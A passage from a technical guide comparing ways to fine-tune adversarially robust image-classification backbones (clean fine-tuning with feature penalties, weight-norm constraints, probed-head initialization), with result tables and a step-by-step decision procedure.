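| All weights, 50 epochs | Standard ConvNeXt-B, pretrained on ImageNet-22k | 66% |
| All weights, 5 epochs | Robust ConvNeXt-T | 26% |
| Head only, 50 epochs | Robust DeiT-S, a small transformer | 30% |

Robust backbones do best when training is short or limited to the head. After 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, a standard backbone does best, but it was pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a much larger dataset than the one used for the robust backbones. When ConvNeXt-B is pretrained only on ImageNet-1k, the standard and robust versions both average 55% with the TRADES loss. With enough training, then, pretraining data can matter more than robust pretraining.

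This near-tie is consistent with the larger gaps at 4/255 in the previous table. Clean and corrupted images make up two fifths of the guide's score, which dilutes any advantage under attack. The guide's experiments also used separately tuned learning rates for the head and the backbone, chosen by adversarial loss. Ngnawé and colleagues chose learning rates by clean accuracy, so better tuning might have prevented some of their fixed-budget failures.

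The guide recommends probing as a way to predict the results of full fine-tuning with less computation, because probing predicted them better than five epochs of full fine-tuning did. But the prediction is unreliable for the highest-ranked configurations. The one that ranked first with only a new head ranked 37th out of 80 after full fine-tuning. Probing also saves only about 10% of the computation when both methods run for 50 epochs with ten attack steps per update. Probing for fewer epochs, or with a single-step attack, would be a more useful screening test.

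### Fine-tuning a robust backbone on clean images

With a robust backbone, the user can avoid attacks during training by fine-tuning on clean images and trying to keep the robustness the backbone already has. Without precautions, fine-tuning can lose that robustness. Nern and colleagues compared a natural head, natural full fine-tuning, and a two-stage method that fits the head first and then trains all the weights. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 backbone and 1/255 for the ImageNet one.

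| Backbone → target task | Sensitivity score before fine-tuning | Head only | All weights | Head, then all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 → CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 42.2% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-100 → Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 56.2% | 40.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 → Intel Image | 1.05 | 56.8% | 7.5% | 27.1% |
| ImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 15.8% | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| ImageNet → Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 0% | 63.5% | 73.9% |
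| ImageNet → Intel Image | 2.75 | 85.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |

On the CIFAR-100 backbone, full fine-tuning raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 70.9% to 94.2% but removed almost all the robustness. Fitting the head first did not prevent this loss. On the ImageNet backbone, fine-tuning helped most where the sensitivity score was high.

Nern and colleagues suggest that a high score may mean the backbone needs fine-tuning. The three ImageNet rows fit this idea, but both high scores come from enlarged small images tested at a budget of only 1/255. Clean fine-tuning might not help at 4/255, even where the score is high.

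Shafahi and colleagues limited the damage with a penalty that keeps the features close to those of the original robust backbone g₀:

$$\min_{W,\theta}\; L\big(Wg_\theta(x),y\big)+\lambda\,\big\|g_\theta(x)-g_0(x)\big\|_2 .$$

They trained only the head for the first half of the run, then updated the backbone too, except for its batch-normalization layers. A larger λ keeps the backbone closer to its starting point. For CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 at 8/255, λ = 0.005 raised clean accuracy from the frozen backbone's 72.05% to 79.35% and left robust accuracy almost unchanged at 17.61%. With λ = 0.001, clean accuracy reached 86.15%, but robust accuracy fell to 4.70%.

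The penalty compares features only on clean images, so it does not directly stop g(x+δ) from moving away from g(x). This may be why robustness disappears quickly once λ is too small. Training needs no attacks, but choosing λ means training a model for each candidate value and attacking it on validation images.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *CARTL*, limit how much the retrained layers can amplify a perturbation. Their fine-tuning method divides each weight matrix in those layers by its largest singular value, the most that the matrix can stretch any vector, and multiplies it by a constant β of at most 1:

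$$W_*=\beta\,\frac{W}{\sigma_{\max}(W)} .$$

The full method also changes pretraining. It adds a penalty on the distance between the features of clean and attacked images at the layer where fine-tuning will begin. The user must therefore choose that layer before pretraining the backbone, which rules out most downloaded models. The constraint on the weights works without this step, as the next table shows for transfer from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by PGD-100 accuracy at 8/255.

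| Retrained blocks | Ordinary fine-tuning | Constrained fine-tuning | Constrained, with special pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 4 | 83.2% / 25.2% | 83.7% / 26.3% | 85.5% / 28.5% |
| Last 6 | 86.9% / 25.4% | 86.9% / 28.0% | 87.8% / 30.9% |
| Last 8 | 90.8% / 18.5% | 90.9% / 30.0% | 91.3% / 29.3% |

With eight retrained blocks, the constraint adds 11 points of robust accuracy without reducing clean accuracy. Special pretraining adds nothing in this row, though it adds about two to three points in the other two. Chen and colleagues also report that their full method had about 28 points more robust accuracy than the feature penalty of Shafahi and colleagues when both had about 90% clean accuracy. They tested only with PGD, so these figures might be lower under AutoAttack.

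A simpler change is to freeze parts of batch normalization. In ordinary fine-tuning of the last eight blocks, freezing the stored averages in the early layers and the trainable scale and shift in the later ones raised robust accuracy from 14.4% to 18.5%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 points.

### Starting adversarial fine-tuning from a probed head

Adversarial fine-tuning of a robust backbone usually begins with a random head. The random weights contain no useful information about the classes, so the gradients they pass into the backbone can damage its features before the head has learned anything. Hua and colleagues avoid this by fitting an adversarial linear probe first and starting from its head. They initialize any added adapters or LoRA matrices to zero, so the network begins with exactly the probe's predictions.

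With full fine-tuning of Swin, this raised average PGD-10 accuracy over five datasets from 40.04% to 46.25% and clean accuracy from 76.28% to 84.01%. Two thirds of the robustness gain came from one dataset.

| Target task | Probe only | Full fine-tuning, random head | Full fine-tuning, probed head |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 37.30% | 59.12% | 60.85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25.46% | 35.62% | 37.38% |
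| Caltech256 | 54.47% | 49.13% | 55.42% |
| CUB-200 | 24.56% | 31.55% | 32.03% |
| Stanford Dogs | 45.45% | 24.79% | 45.57% |

On Stanford Dogs, fine-tuning added almost nothing to the probe. Clean accuracy and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 and 8/255 stayed the same. The 21-point gain over starting with a random head therefore comes from avoiding the damage that fine-tuning with a random head does to the backbone. The best learning rate was ten times lower than with a random head, which would keep the backbone close to its starting point. Across the other datasets, the average gain is 2.6 points.

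Caltech256 better shows the benefit of combining the two stages. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, full fine-tuning from the probed head reaches 70.4% accuracy, almost 5 points above the probe alone and 8 above full fine-tuning from a random head.

The benefit is less consistent for small additions. Starting from a probed head raised the five-dataset average by 0.9 points for adapters, 2.2 for LoRA and 0.5 for bias tuning, but it lowered robust accuracy on CUB-200 for all three. The probe was weak on that dataset, and a small addition may not be able to change the model enough to recover from a poor start.

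The extra stage makes training considerably slower. On Stanford Dogs, fitting the head to clean images, by gradient descent or logistic regression, took little additional time and also improved the final robustness, though not as much as training the head adversarially. Single-step attacks also save time. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* found them almost as effective as PGD in a similar two-stage procedure.

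### A decision procedure

The probe and the sensitivity score can narrow these options before anyone starts a long training run. The thresholds below come from a few experiments and are only rough guides.

1. Fix the norm and the budget, and decide whether the backbone's weights may change. If they may not, or if the application needs a proof at a small L2 budget, try a denoiser. First measure the classifier's average accuracy on single noisy, denoised images. Certified accuracy cannot exceed twice this figure, because each certified image must be classified correctly on more than half of its noisy copies.

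2. If a robust backbone is available, compute its sensitivity score on unlabelled images from the target task and from its pretraining data. In Nern and colleagues' experiments, robustness transferred well when the first score was up to about twice the second, and poorly when it was 12 or 42 times as high. After a high score, try another input size before changing any weights.

3. Fit a natural and an adversarial head, and test both with AutoAttack. If the adversarial head is robust enough, stop there. If it is not, compare the natural head's clean accuracy with that of natural full fine-tuning. A gap of a few percent suggests that the features suit the task and that full adversarial fine-tuning may add little. A larger gap means that the backbone should adapt.

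4. If the probe is robust enough but too inaccurate on clean images, fine-tune on clean images with the feature penalty or the weight constraint. Recompute the sensitivity score as training proceeds, and compare it with the typical size of the features. When ordinary fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 destroyed the CIFAR-100 backbone's robustness, the score rose from 0.98 to 8.93. A sharp rise is a reason to run an attack at once.

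5. If the probe is not robust enough, run adversarial fine-tuning from its head with a low learning rate. Keep the probe as a fallback, since fine-tuning can end up below it.

6. If only a standard backbone is available, run one adversarial probe at the intended budget. At 4/255 or more it will probably fail, and the next step is full adversarial fine-tuning with a gradually rising budget. LoRA is worth a trial if memory is short, but discard the run if clean accuracy stays near chance. Choose between standard backbones with short trials of this fine-tuning, because their probes may all score close to zero and a high sensitivity score does not show how well a backbone will adapt.
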